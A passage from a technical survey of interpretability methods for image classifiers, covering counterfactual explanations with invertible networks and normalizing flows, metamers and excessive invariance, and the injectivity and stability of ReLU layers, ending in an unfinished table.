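In the FakeMNIST data set, an image's class depends only on which of ten pixels in the top-left corner is white. Each image also contains a handwritten digit unrelated to its class. The counterfactual method ECINN moved the white pixel to the position for the new class and left the digit alone. At the decision boundary, the white pixel almost disappeared. With ordinary MNIST digits, the counterfactuals kept the slant and stroke width of the original, so a narrow, tilted 1 became a narrow, tilted 0.

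ECINN had more difficulty with photographs of faces. It made frowning people smile without visibly changing their hair or background, but some results looked unrealistic, particularly when a mouth had to open or close. Hvilshøj and colleagues attributed this to their smaller networks, which had about 40 million parameters, compared with around 200 million in earlier work on flows. Inverting an edited feature vector can also magnify small errors.

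The invertible networks classified faces nearly as well as Inception-V3, a conventional network that received larger images. Their error rates were higher on three of four labels, including smiling (7.4% against 6.6%) and heavy makeup (12.7% against 10.8%), but lower on lipstick (4.9% against 5.7%).

Hvilshøj and colleagues also subtracted each original image from its counterfactual to see where the two differed. For the lipstick classifier, the differences covered the whole face and looked almost the same as for the makeup classifier. The researchers concluded that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup in general. That may be true, but the difference image doesn't establish it, for the same reason that the change in x₂ was misleading above. People who wear lipstick often wear other makeup, so the inverse may change the eyes and cheeks along with the lips even if only the lips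 affect the score. Editing the lips alone and running the classifier again would be a better test.

### Explaining another classifier through a flow

ECINN uses the inverse of the classifier it explains. Most classifiers have no inverse, so researchers explain them by training a separate flow on the same kind of data. The flow provides a space for making realistic edits, and the classifier only labels the results.

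Dombrowski and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2022, search in the latent space of such a flow, the space in which the data follow a simple Gaussian. Let g be the map from a latent vector z to an image and f_t(x) the classifier's probability for the target class t. The method works as follows:

1. Invert the flow to find the latent vector z = g⁻¹(x) of the original image.
2. Compute how a small change in z would affect f_t(g(z)), and change z in the direction that raises it fastest.
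3. Repeat until the classifier is confident of the target class, usually at 99%, and return the image g(z).

The same search on the pixels themselves usually produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but has a different label. The classifier has seen only realistic images in training, so its response to unrealistic changes is poorly determined, and the search exploits this. Searching in latent space changes the direction of each step. If J is the Jacobian of g, a small step of size λ moves the image by approximately

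λ J Jᵀ ∇f_t(x)

while a search on the pixels moves it by λ∇f_t(x). The matrix J Jᵀ shrinks directions in which the flow produces little variation. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a well-trained flow, the part of the step that leads away from the data vanishes as the data become concentrated on a lower-dimensional surface.

The example with T also shows this effect. Suppose the flow maps latent vectors to inputs by g = T⁻¹, and a separate classifier has score 2x₁ − 2. At (3, −8), the gradient of the score is (2, 0), and multiplying it by J Jᵀ gives (2, −12), which points along the curve x₂ = 1 − x₁². A search that lowers the score therefore follows the curve and reaches the decision boundary at (1, 0). Here the change in x₂ comes from the flow, because the classifier does not contain T. With a different flow, the same classifier's decision could have a different explanation.

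Dombrowski and colleagues used points along a spiral in three dimensions to test 1,000 searches on the input and 1,000 in latent space. All reached the target confidence. The median distance from the spiral was 2.34 for searches on the input and 0.01 for searches in latent space.

They then used Real NVP and Glow flows to explain conventional networks for digits, faces and chest X-rays. To turn a healthy X-ray into one with an enlarged heart, the search mostly brightened the centre of the picture. They also applied the search to a network that counts people in pictures of a shopping mall, and it added or removed pedestrians. The outputs of independently trained networks matched the new labels and counts much more often for these images than for adversarial examples.

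The search needs the classifier's gradients but no retraining, and one flow can serve many classifiers. The main drawback is memory use, since every layer of the flow must hold as many numbers as the image. For photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the flow with StyleGAN, an image generator without an exact inverse. This approach scales well but may lose details. In one face picture, a smaller generator of this kind got an arm wrong before the search began.

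Restricting the search to realistic images also limits what an audit can find. A search in latent space tends to miss adversarial examples, which expose real weaknesses in the classifier.

### Flows for tabular data

Counterfactuals can also show people what to change, for example how much more income an applicant would need for a loan. Such data often mix continuous numbers with categories, and a continuous flow can't model categories directly. In *CeFlow*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) added learned noise to the category codes to make them continuous. They trained the flow on labels from a separate classifier, then shifted the latent vector between class averages as in ECINN. Their published formula uses the absolute difference between the averages, which would lose the direction of the shift, so they presumably meant the signed difference.

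Duong and colleagues compared CeFlow with six other methods on data about law students, prisoners and loan applicants. CeFlow reached the desired class every time and took 72% to 94% less time than the others. Its results also varied far less because its encoder, unlike those in methods based on variational autoencoders, adds no random sampling. The gains in quality were smaller. On the loan data, the average distance from the original was 2.964, against 2.991 for the next best method. On the student data, another method found closer counterfactuals (3.111 against 3.228) but succeeded only 94% of the time. The step size α needed tuning for each data set, and the best values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

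Other methods use the flow's density instead of editing its latent vectors. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) searches directly over the inputs and uses a flow to favour those that are common in the target class. *DiCoFlex* (2025) trains a flow to generate a range of counterfactuals for a given input and target class, so a user can choose among them.

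*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses how advice based on one model may fail for another. It trains the flow on how much a group of models agree about each example. The user can then ask for counterfactuals that more of the models agree on, without retraining the flow.

### What evaluations measure

A good counterfactual should change the decision, look realistic and differ little from the original. These goals can conflict, and some common metrics rank the wrong images higher. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) compares ECINN with a plain gradient search on the pixels and with a search guided by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives the results for faces.

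| Measure | Gradient search | Guided search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target class | 96.1% | 81.1% | 99.3% |
| Size of the change (lower is better) | 147 | 344 | 684 |
| IM1 (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Second classifier agrees | 82.8% | 32.8% | 89.9% |

IM1 compares how well two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, one trained on the target class and one on the original class. The Fréchet distance uses a network's features to measure how much the counterfactuals as a group differ from real images. The researchers judged ECINN's images by eye to be the most realistic, but ECINN also changed the inputs the most. The three methods had very similar IM1 scores. On a related metric, IM2, an almost black picture scored better than a recognizable 8.

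The numbers also depend on technical choices. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the range of the pixel values and retrained the scoring models, agreement with a second classifier fell from 73% to 48% for the same digit images from the gradient search, while ECINN's agreement stayed above 90%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ECINN explained an invertible network and the two searches explained a conventional one. Hvilshøj and colleagues had also designed ECINN.

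They recommended combining a measure of realism with agreement from other classifiers, which tiny adversarial changes rarely fool. But agreement doesn't show that a counterfactual reveals what the original classifier uses. In the example with T, a second classifier trained on data along the curve might rely on x₂. It would then accept counterfactuals that follow the curve and reject those that change only x₁, even though the original classifier ignores x₂.

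In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a classifier. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in leg position. They made the animals' colour and block shape correlate with the class, and measured how much the trained network relied on each attribute. Changing the leg position flipped 41.7% of the network's predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape.

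The network, an INN followed by a linear classifier, had an accuracy of 96.7%. To make counterfactuals, Sixt and colleagues added αw to the features, which changes the score by exactly α‖w‖², and mapped the result back to an image with the inverse of the INN. In the main study, 240 participants judged which attributes mattered to the network. Each saw either the counterfactuals, groups of images that illustrated patterns in the network's activations, or a baseline of 50 images sorted by the network's score.

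The counterfactuals did about as well as the baseline overall, although they helped participants identify some attributes more accurately. The activation patterns did worse than the baseline. An exact inverse guarantees that each picture has the score the researchers intended, up to rounding, but not that people can tell from the picture which change mattered.

### Comparison with diffusion and flow matching

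Many recent image methods use other generators. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) edits a photograph with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. At each step, the method pushes the image towards the target class while penalizing differences from the original. If the classifier's decision doesn't change, the method gives the target class more weight and starts again. The method can explain ordinary classifiers, but it needs repeated gradient calculations, whereas ECINN needs two passes.

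*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to boundary projection. It trains a linear classifier on the features of a large pretrained image model to imitate the classifier under study. It then calculates, without a search, a change along a chosen feature direction that reverses the sign of the linear classifier's score. If that direction is w, the step is exactly twice as long as the projection step. A diffusion model turns the edited features back into an image. Both the imitation and the reconstruction are approximate, whereas the method of Zhuang and colleagues needs neither approximation.

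Flow matching, another alternative, trains a network to predict the velocity at which points should move from one distribution to another. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use it for images, and *FlowCF* (2026) uses it for tabular data. According to *FlowCF*, normalizing flows restrict the architecture and learn a density, while a counterfactual requires moving an input from one class to another.

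The main argument for normalizing flows is still that they give an exact density. *DiCoFlex* cites this as flows' advantage over diffusion models and generative adversarial networks such as StyleGAN, because it lets researchers train directly on the probability of a counterfactual. But *HyConEx* (2025) produces counterfactuals for tabular data in a single pass without an exact inverse, using a network that outputs a separate linear classifier for each input.

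## Finding inputs that a network cannot tell apart

A metamer is an input that gives a network the same activation, or the same logits, as another input that looks different to a person. Unlike a counterfactual, it leaves the network's decision unchanged. The term comes from research on human perception, where it describes things that differ physically but look or sound the same. Metamers show an auditor which differences a classifier ignores. If a picture of a cat has exactly the same logits as a picture of a dog, the classifier must label at least one of them wrongly.

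### Swapping the part that the logits leave out

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues used an INN to produce metamers without a search. Their fully invertible RevNet resembles the i-RevNet but has no lossy steps at the end, so it outputs as many numbers as it receives. The first outputs, one per class, are the logits z_s, and the rest form a remainder z_n, which has no effect on the classification. If a photograph has 150,528 numbers and there are 1,000 classes, the remainder has 149,528 numbers.

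To make a metamer, one runs the network F on two images, joins the logits of the first to the remainder of the second, and inverts the result:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s(x₁), z_n(x₂))

Suppose F(a, b) = (a + b, b), where the first output is the only logit and the second is the remainder. The inputs (3, 2) and (1, 7) give (5, 2) and (8, 7). Combining the logit 5 with the remainder 7 gives (5, 7), which the inverse maps to (−2, 7). This input has the same logit as (3, 2), so the classifier can't tell them apart. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues called this procedure metameric sampling. Computing each resulting input, or metamer, takes one inverse pass, and its logits match the original's up to rounding error.

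They first tried it on points from two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. The network was trained to identify which sphere each point came from. It could do this for ordinary test points, but metameric sampling found large regions of inputs that it misclassified.

For example, a classifier could take a shortcut and add up the squares of only the first 50 coordinates. The sum is about 0.5 for a random point on the inner sphere and about 50 for one on the outer sphere, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake on test data. But if the other 50 coordinates of an inner-sphere point are enlarged until its distance from the center is 10, the point lies on the outer sphere and the classifier still assigns it to the inner one.

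The same thing happened with MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, where the metamers looked like the image that had supplied the remainder. Combining the logits of one digit with the remainder of another produced a picture of the second digit, which the network classified as the first. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues concluded that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image in this way. On ImageNet, the fully invertible network was a usable classifier, though somewhat weaker than a ResNet-50, with a top-1 error of 29.5% compared with 24.7%.

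Adversarial examples had already shown that networks are too sensitive to changes that people don't notice. These metamers showed the opposite failure, in which the logits stay the same when the object in the picture changes. The researchers called this excessive invariance.

### Why cross-entropy training allows this

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues analysed this loss with mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how many bits z provides about the class y. Because F is invertible, its two outputs together contain all the information that the image x provides about the class:

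I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about y that the remainder adds once the logits are known. Minimising the cross-entropy increases the first term on the right, I(y; z_s), but does not limit I(y; z_n), the information about y in the remainder alone, so the remainder can duplicate the information in the logits. If several features each identify a digit, the logits may depend on one of them while the others end up in the remainder.

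To measure this, the researchers trained a second classifier on only the remainder, the part of the output that the network did not use for classification. For a network trained with cross-entropy on MNIST, the second classifier misclassified only 0.34% of the digits.

They then added a term to the loss that penalises class information in the remainder. In this independence cross-entropy, the network F and a second classifier D work against each other:

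min over F, max over D:  −log p_F(y | z_s) + log p_D(y | z_n)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, D learns to predict the class from the remainder, and F learns to produce remainders from which D can't predict it.

After this training, a classifier on the remainder had an error of 27.70%, while the logits classified test digits about as well as before. This error is much higher than after ordinary training, but well below the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that the remainder still contains at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, compared with almost all of them after ordinary training.

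The researchers also changed MNIST so that an added feature, such as the position of a pixel, revealed the class during training but not during testing. The extra loss reduced the error on these tests too. They proved that, under certain conditions, the logits keep all the available class information even when the data change. One condition is that the change doesn't itself put class information into the remainder. An attacker who chooses the inputs doesn't have to meet that condition.

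### Whether the mixed outputs are a fair test

One objection to metameric sampling is that the logits of one image and the remainder of another may form a combination that no real image produces. The metamers follow the distribution of real images only if logits and remainder are statistically independent, so that

p(z_s, z_n) = p(z_s) · p(z_n)

The 0.34% error shows that this was not the case for the MNIST network. If the remainder almost always reveals the digit, an image with the logits of a 3 almost never has the remainder of an 8. In ordinary use, the network would therefore hardly ever receive a metamer that combines the two. Such a metamer shows that a visible change to an image can leave the logits unchanged, but it does not measure how often the classifier errs on ordinary images.

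Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-152, a conventional classifier with no inverse. They adjusted the pixels of an image over 3,000 steps to minimise the squared difference between its 1,000 logits and those of another image. They found images with different content and closely matching logits, so invertible layers do not cause the problem.

This answers only part of the objection, since a search over pixels can also produce images outside the distribution of real images. Such a search also blurs the line between the two kinds of failure. Suppose it changes a photograph of a dog very slightly until its logits match those of a cat photograph. The result is a metamer of the cat photograph, because the two have the same logits but show different animals. It is also an ordinary adversarial example relative to the original dog photograph, because a tiny change to the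 image has changed the logits a lot. The ResNet-152 experiment can't show which description better explains the error.

Training a network to avoid one of these failures can also make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that making a model ignore all pixel changes below a fixed size can make it ignore some that matter. For example, changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another, and a network trained to keep its answer after any change of that size will then be wrong.

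### Attaching an INN to an ordinary network

Ordinary networks have no stored remainder to swap. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, trained an INN to supply one, and left the network itself unchanged. Let Φ be the part of the network up to the layer under study, and z = Φ(x) its activation. The method has two training stages:

1. Train an autoencoder on images. Its encoder E compresses each image x into a code z̄, usually of 128 numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into an image.
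2. Keep Φ and E fixed and train a conditional INN t, which computes v = t(z̄ | z). The list v should contain whatever the code holds that the activation z does not.

The INN consists of affine coupling layers whose scales and shifts also depend on z. For any fixed z, one can therefore invert the map from z̄ to v, even though Φ has no inverse. The loss for each image is, apart from a constant,

½ ‖t(E(x) | Φ(x))‖² − log |det J|

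where J is the Jacobian of t with respect to the code. This is the usual loss for a normalizing flow, and it pushes v towards a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on z.

After training, one draws a random v from the Gaussian, computes the code t⁻¹(v | z) and decodes it into an image. Repeating this with new values of v gives a range of images for the same activation. The layer has kept the features that stay the same across these images and discarded those that vary.

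For example, suppose the code z̄ is a single number and, across images with activation z, has a mean of 2z and a standard deviation of 3. The trained INN would be t(z̄ | z) = (z̄ − 2z)/3. For z = 4, drawing v = 1 gives the code 11, and drawing v = −1 gives 5. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead, the codes would be 8.1 and 7.9, and the two decoded images would look almost the same. The spread of the samples thus measures how much images with the same activation can differ.

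The match between the samples and z is only approximate. The list v has as many numbers as the code, although z already determines part of the code. The encoder adds random noise to its codes so that t can still map them to a full Gaussian. The encoder also reduces the 49,152 numbers in an image of 128 by 128 pixels to 128, and the method can't identify details lost in this step as ones the network ignores.

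Rombach and colleagues reconstructed images from several layers of AlexNet and compared them with those from a decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016. By Fréchet distance, where lower means more realistic, the two methods were close at the last convolutional layer (23.6 against 25.2). When the only input was the final class probabilities, the INN scored 27.4 and the older decoder 352.6. The older decoder also produces only one image per activation, while the INN can be sampled to produce very different ones.

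They also studied FaceNet, a face-recognition network, by drawing 250 samples for each of 100 faces at several depths. The variance among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in samples from deeper layers, which is desirable because the network should recognize people from any angle. But glasses remained visible in samples from every layer, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

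### Translating activations into concepts

Differences between images that produce the same activation show what a layer ignores, but a person still has to describe those differences. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained an invertible neural network (INN) T that converts an activation into groups of numbers, one per concept, plus a residual group for everything else. Because T is invertible, the groups together contain exactly the information in the activation.

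The training data are pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. Let a and b be the translated activations of the two images and a_F and b_F their groups for the shared concept F. The loss contains the term

‖b_F − σ a_F‖² / (1 − σ²)

where σ is a correlation between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.9, and a single number per group, values of 1 and 1 give a loss of about 0.05, while 1 and −1 give 19. For every other group, the second image contributes only ‖b_k‖², which is 1 whether its value is 1 or −1. Training therefore makes the shared group similar within each pair and leaves the other groups free to differ. The loss also contains a flow's usual log-determinant term.

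The number of dimensions for each group comes from a simple estimate of how strongly the activations of paired images correlate. Esser and colleagues tested it on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with random colours. Out of 64 dimensions, an autoencoder's representation used 19 for colour and 12 for the digit. A classifier trained to recognize the digit used 11 for colour and 22 for the digit.

They then changed one group at a time, inverted T, and ran the classifier's final layer on the edited activation. The output changed a lot when they edited the digit group and hardly at all when they edited the colour group, so the activation seems to have retained some colour information that made little difference to the decision. This test is better evidence about the classifier than a generated picture, because it uses the classifier's own final layer and no decoder. However, the edited activation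 might be one that no image produces.

Labelled pairs are often hard to find, so Esser and colleagues also let a user draw two sketches, such as one with round shapes and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program then made the pairs by applying both styles to the training images. In an experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces, the output was sensitive to how round the shapes in an image were, but not to how grey the image was.

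Rombach and colleagues combined the two INNs to follow a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned ColorMNIST. They trained an interpretation for each of 20 checkpoints and measured how much of the variation in each concept the activation explained:

| Concept | After 4,000 steps | After 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

These figures show that the network discarded most of the colour information before its last layer, rather than only in that layer. The colours were random, so a decoder couldn't have guessed them from the digits.

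They also used the concepts to check the result about glasses. They swapped single concepts between faces, decoded the edited faces and ran FaceNet on them. Changing the glasses or the gender moved FaceNet's output particularly far. This supports the earlier finding, although editing one concept may also change related features. For example, changing a face's gender also changed the length of the hair.

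### What comes from the network and what from the decoder

Rombach and colleagues sampled only codes that are likely for natural images. They noted that this excludes adversarial examples, and one of their experiments shows the practical effect.

They made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a Siamese cat so that ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They then combined the activation of the attacked photograph with the v of the original and decoded the result. When they used activations from deeper layers, the decoded image gradually looked less like the cat and more like a mountain lion. This shows how the attack takes effect inside the network. But the input that actually produced the deep activation still looked like a Siamese cat, and a method that samples only natural images would be very unlikely to return that input.

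Correlations in the training data can also mislead an auditor, as with lipstick and other makeup in ECINN's counterfactuals. When Esser and colleagues modified an autoencoder's representation to make faces more bearded, the gender also changed in three of four examples.

One way to check the generated images is to run each through the original network and compare activations. Rombach and colleagues reported no such check for their samples. Later methods replaced the autoencoder and INN with a diffusion model. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) gave their diffusion model the 2,048 averaged features of a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The samples closely resembled the original image, so they concluded that the features retain many of its details.

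Neukirch and Vielhaben ran the check on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers. They gave the diffusion model either the full grid of features from the last layer before averaging, or only the averages. The similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the original and regenerated features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Classifier and input | Similarity | Same top class | Fréchet distance |
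|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full grid | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt, full grid | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2, full grid | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50, averages | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt, averages | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2, averages | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

The images made from averages were about as realistic as those the diffusion model produced from a written class name, which had a Fréchet distance of around 29. But the network gave about four in five of them a different top class from the original, so realism is not evidence that an image matches the activation. Even the best images from the full grid had noticeably different features from the originals, so they are not metamers in the strict sense.

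Neukirch and Vielhaben also tested the images made for each classifier on the other two. Images made from ConvNeXt's features kept their top class 76% of the time in ConvNeXt, 72% in ResNet-50 and 80% in SwinV2. They took this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the diffusion model tends to produce images that any good classifier would recognize, and so hides whatever is peculiar to the network under study.

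Comparisons between networks are more reliable if the decoder stays the same. Rombach and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN to compare two ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ordinary ImageNet and the other on a stylized version in which texture doesn't help tell classes apart. When the inputs were patches of pure texture, samples from the first network showed objects of the matching class. Samples from the second network followed shape instead, and even sketches produced realistic pictures. Because the decoder was the same, the difference must come from the networks or from the INNs trained on them.

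The diffusion model can also show the effect of editing ConvNeXt's features. Neukirch and Vielhaben reduced one concept in the features to a quarter of its strength, generated images from the features before and after the edit with the same random seed, and took the median difference over five such pairs. For pictures of a bird, reducing three different concepts changed the background, the bird's head and breast, and the surrounding branches, respectively. Using the same seed removes much of the diffusion model's randomness from the comparison, but not its bias toward natural images.

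### Metamers without a preference for natural images

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, wanted to know whether networks ignore the same differences as people. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they started from random noise and searched for an input whose activation matched that of a photograph or a recording. They left out the penalty on unnatural images because, they argued, a preference for natural images would "defeat the purpose of the metamer test".

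They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and if, by three separate measures, its activation matched the original's far better than the activations of randomly paired natural examples matched each other. People then sorted the visual metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

For all ten standard vision networks, people recognized metamers from early layers but did little better than guessing with those from the last layers. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results in a task with 793 possible words. Training without labels did not make late-layer metamers easier to recognize.

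Training on stylized images did not make metamers more recognizable either, which is surprising after the BigGAN comparison. Rombach and colleagues looked only at natural images, and the network trained on stylized pictures seemed to rely on shape, much as people do. Feather and colleagues did not restrict their search to natural images, and they found that metamers from such networks were as unrecognizable as those from ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because a network can respond to shape in natural pictures and still give a patch of noise the same activation as one of those pictures.

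Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify attacked images correctly, made the metamers easier to recognize, though never as easy as natural images. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels helped less. Resistance to attack didn't fully explain the benefit. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but one had much more recognizable metamers than the other. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognizability was weak and not statistically significant.

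These results are compatible with the argument that adversarial training can make networks too invariant. That argument concerns small changes to a real image that alter its meaning, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and allowed changes of any size. Adversarial training could make networks miss more of those small changes and still improve the results for images generated from noise.

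The researchers also tested whether networks recognize one another's metamers. Other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks, metamers that were hard for people to recognize were also hard for other networks, so much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. By contrast, other classifiers recognized the diffusion images about as well as the classifier the images came from.

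*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation. It matches the activations of several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognizable, but those made for a group could look natural. An image that matches the original's activations in several networks can't depend on the peculiarities of just one. But those peculiarities are part of what an audit of a single network is meant to find.

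The search method also affects which metamers are found. Feather and colleagues acknowledged that their method matches activations only approximately and may not sample all metamers evenly. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that preserves a unit's response while making the image as different as possible. For the late layers of standard networks, the resulting images were further from the original than ordinary metamers, but other networks recognized these images much more easily. Noise-like metamers therefore show that a network accepts some unrecognizable inputs, but most of the inputs it confuses may not look like noise.

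Recent work has extended the idea beyond image classifiers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) studies what human vision retains by generating scenes that people judge to be the same as an original.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives an example of what a natural-image decoder can miss. Its method adds sparse marks to a white canvas until an image encoder places the result close to a chosen photograph, although people see nothing like the photograph in it. These images don't seem to be faint or partial versions of the real ones, because the similarity to the target didn't rise or fall steadily along a gradual blend from the nearly blank image to the photograph. The paper concludes that there are two separate routes to the same representation,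 one through natural images and one far from them. Sampling with a decoder such as that of Rombach and colleagues follows only the first route, so it suits questions about how a network handles ordinary photographs. Finding inputs that an attacker could use also requires searching without the decoder.

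## When an ordinary ReLU layer can be inverted

A search for metamers can prove that a layer gives two different inputs the same activation, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the layer is injective. For a single ReLU layer, we can tell from the weights whether it is injective. The layer computes ReLU(Wx), where W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Each row w gives one output, which is w · x if that number is positive and 0 otherwise.

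### The spanning condition

A row w of the weight matrix is active at an input x if w · x ≥ 0. Puthawala and colleagues proved that the layer is injective exactly when, for every input x, the active rows span the input space, so no direction is at right angles to all of them.

The condition is necessary because, if the rows active at x don't span the space, some direction v is perpendicular to all of them. Moving x a short distance along v doesn't change the active rows' outputs, and the inactive rows still give 0, so two different inputs give the same output.

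To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose inputs a and b give the same output, and take any row w that is active at their midpoint. If the row's output is positive, w · a and w · b both equal it. If the output is 0, neither w · a nor w · b is positive, but their average isn't negative, so both must be 0. In both cases, w · (a − b) = 0. The rows active at the midpoint span the space, so a − b must be zero, which means a and b are the same input.

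With two inputs and W = I, the identity matrix, the layer fails this test, because the input (−1, −1) activates neither row.

### At least two outputs per input

An injective ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs. For an input x that isn't at right angles to any row of the weight matrix W, the rows active at −x are exactly those inactive at x. Each of these two groups must span the n-dimensional input space, which takes at least n rows, so W needs at least 2n rows.

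Puthawala and colleagues also showed that a layer with exactly 2n rows is injective only if the rows form pairs that point in opposite directions. Suppose a row w has no such partner, and choose x at right angles to w but to no other row. Each of the other 2n − 1 rows is active at either x or −x, so one of these two groups has at most n − 1 rows. Tilting x slightly can put w in the larger group, which leaves the smaller group with too few rows to span the space. An opposite partner would prevent this, because it would join whichever group w did not.

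Puthawala and colleagues built an image generator with such pairs of filters. Its pictures scored about as well as the standard version's, and a second network trained to recover the generator's input did so more accurately.

A later layer only needs to be injective on the outputs that earlier layers can produce, so the width doesn't have to double at every layer, which would multiply it by 1,024 over ten layers. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a random linear map can reduce the output of an injective layer to as few as 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the size of the network's original input, and the combination is still injective with probability 1. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) studies the smallest width that each layer of a deep ReLU network needs.

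### How stable the inverse is

The simplest injective layer stacks I on top of −I. With two inputs, it maps (x₁, x₂) to

(ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(−x₂))

For example, (3, −2) becomes (3, 0, 0, 2). Subtracting the last two numbers from the first two gives back (3, −2).

Let σ be the smallest singular value of the active rows, taking the worst case over all inputs. In this layer, every input activates at least one row of each pair, and σ = 1. Puthawala and colleagues proved that the inverse Lipschitz constant c of an injective layer is at least

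σ / √(2m)

Here m = 4, so the guarantee is 1/√8, or about 0.35. The true value of c is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart, and their outputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), are √2 apart, so c can't be higher than 1/√2. No other pair has a lower ratio of output distance to input distance. If a coordinate has the same sign in both inputs, the layer preserves the difference. If it is p in one input and −q in the other, the outputs differ by p in one place and by q in another, and p² + q² is at least half of (p + q)².

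*Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) proved that c = σ/√2 for every layer that pairs each row with its exact negative. For injective ReLU layers in general, it proved that c is between σ/2 and σ. The lower bound doesn't weaken as the layer gets wider. For a layer made of I and −I with 100 inputs, the older guarantee drops to 0.05, while the new one stays at 0.5 and c itself stays at 0.71.

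The older proof follows the straight line between two inputs x and y, and its bound weakens with the number of rows that may switch on or off along it. Freeman and Haider looked only at the midpoint. If a row is active there and at x but not at y, its output changes by w · x, which is at least half of w · (x − y). Every row that is active at the midpoint therefore preserves at least half of the difference between w · x and w · y. The best constant that holds for all injective layers is between 0.5σ and 0.71σ, and its exact value is an open problem. The constant matters more in deep networks, because the guarantees for successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a guarantee of 0.5 each have a combined guarantee of about 0.001.

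### How wide a random layer must be

Random rows almost never form exact opposite pairs, so a layer with random weights has to be wider. Theorists usually study weights drawn independently from a Gaussian, with n and m both large and the ratio m/n fixed. Any n rows of such a matrix are linearly independent with probability 1, so the layer meets the spanning condition, and is therefore injective, if every direction activates at least n rows.

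A fixed direction activates about half of the rows, and earlier work had shown that 2.1 outputs per input usually suffice to invert the layer around one given input. Injectivity requires more, because it depends on the direction that activates the fewest rows. Puthawala and colleagues found a direction that activates few rows by averaging all the rows and reversing the result. With three outputs per input, this direction activates only about 28% of the rows, but injectivity requires at least a third. They used this to prove that layers with fewer than about 3.4 outputs per input are almost never injective when n is large.

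Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, raised this bound to 4 with a short argument. For just under 2n random rows, there is almost always a direction that activates none of them. In a layer with fewer than 4n rows, we can choose such a direction for the first 2n or so. This choice doesn't depend on the remaining rows, so the direction activates about half of them, which is fewer than n.

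The width proven to be enough has also fallen. Puthawala and colleagues showed that a ratio of 10.5 suffices, and Paleka and Clum later reduced this to 9.091. A geometric calculation had suggested that the true threshold was 8.34. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2024), Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues refuted this by proving that about 7.65 is enough. They also used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to predict a threshold near 6.7.

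Xie then proved the formula behind this prediction. As n grows, the probability that the layer is injective tends to 0 below a sharp threshold and to 1 above it. An exact calculation places the threshold below 7, but its decimal value has only been estimated numerically.

| Outputs per input | Random Gaussian layer | Status |
|---|---|---|
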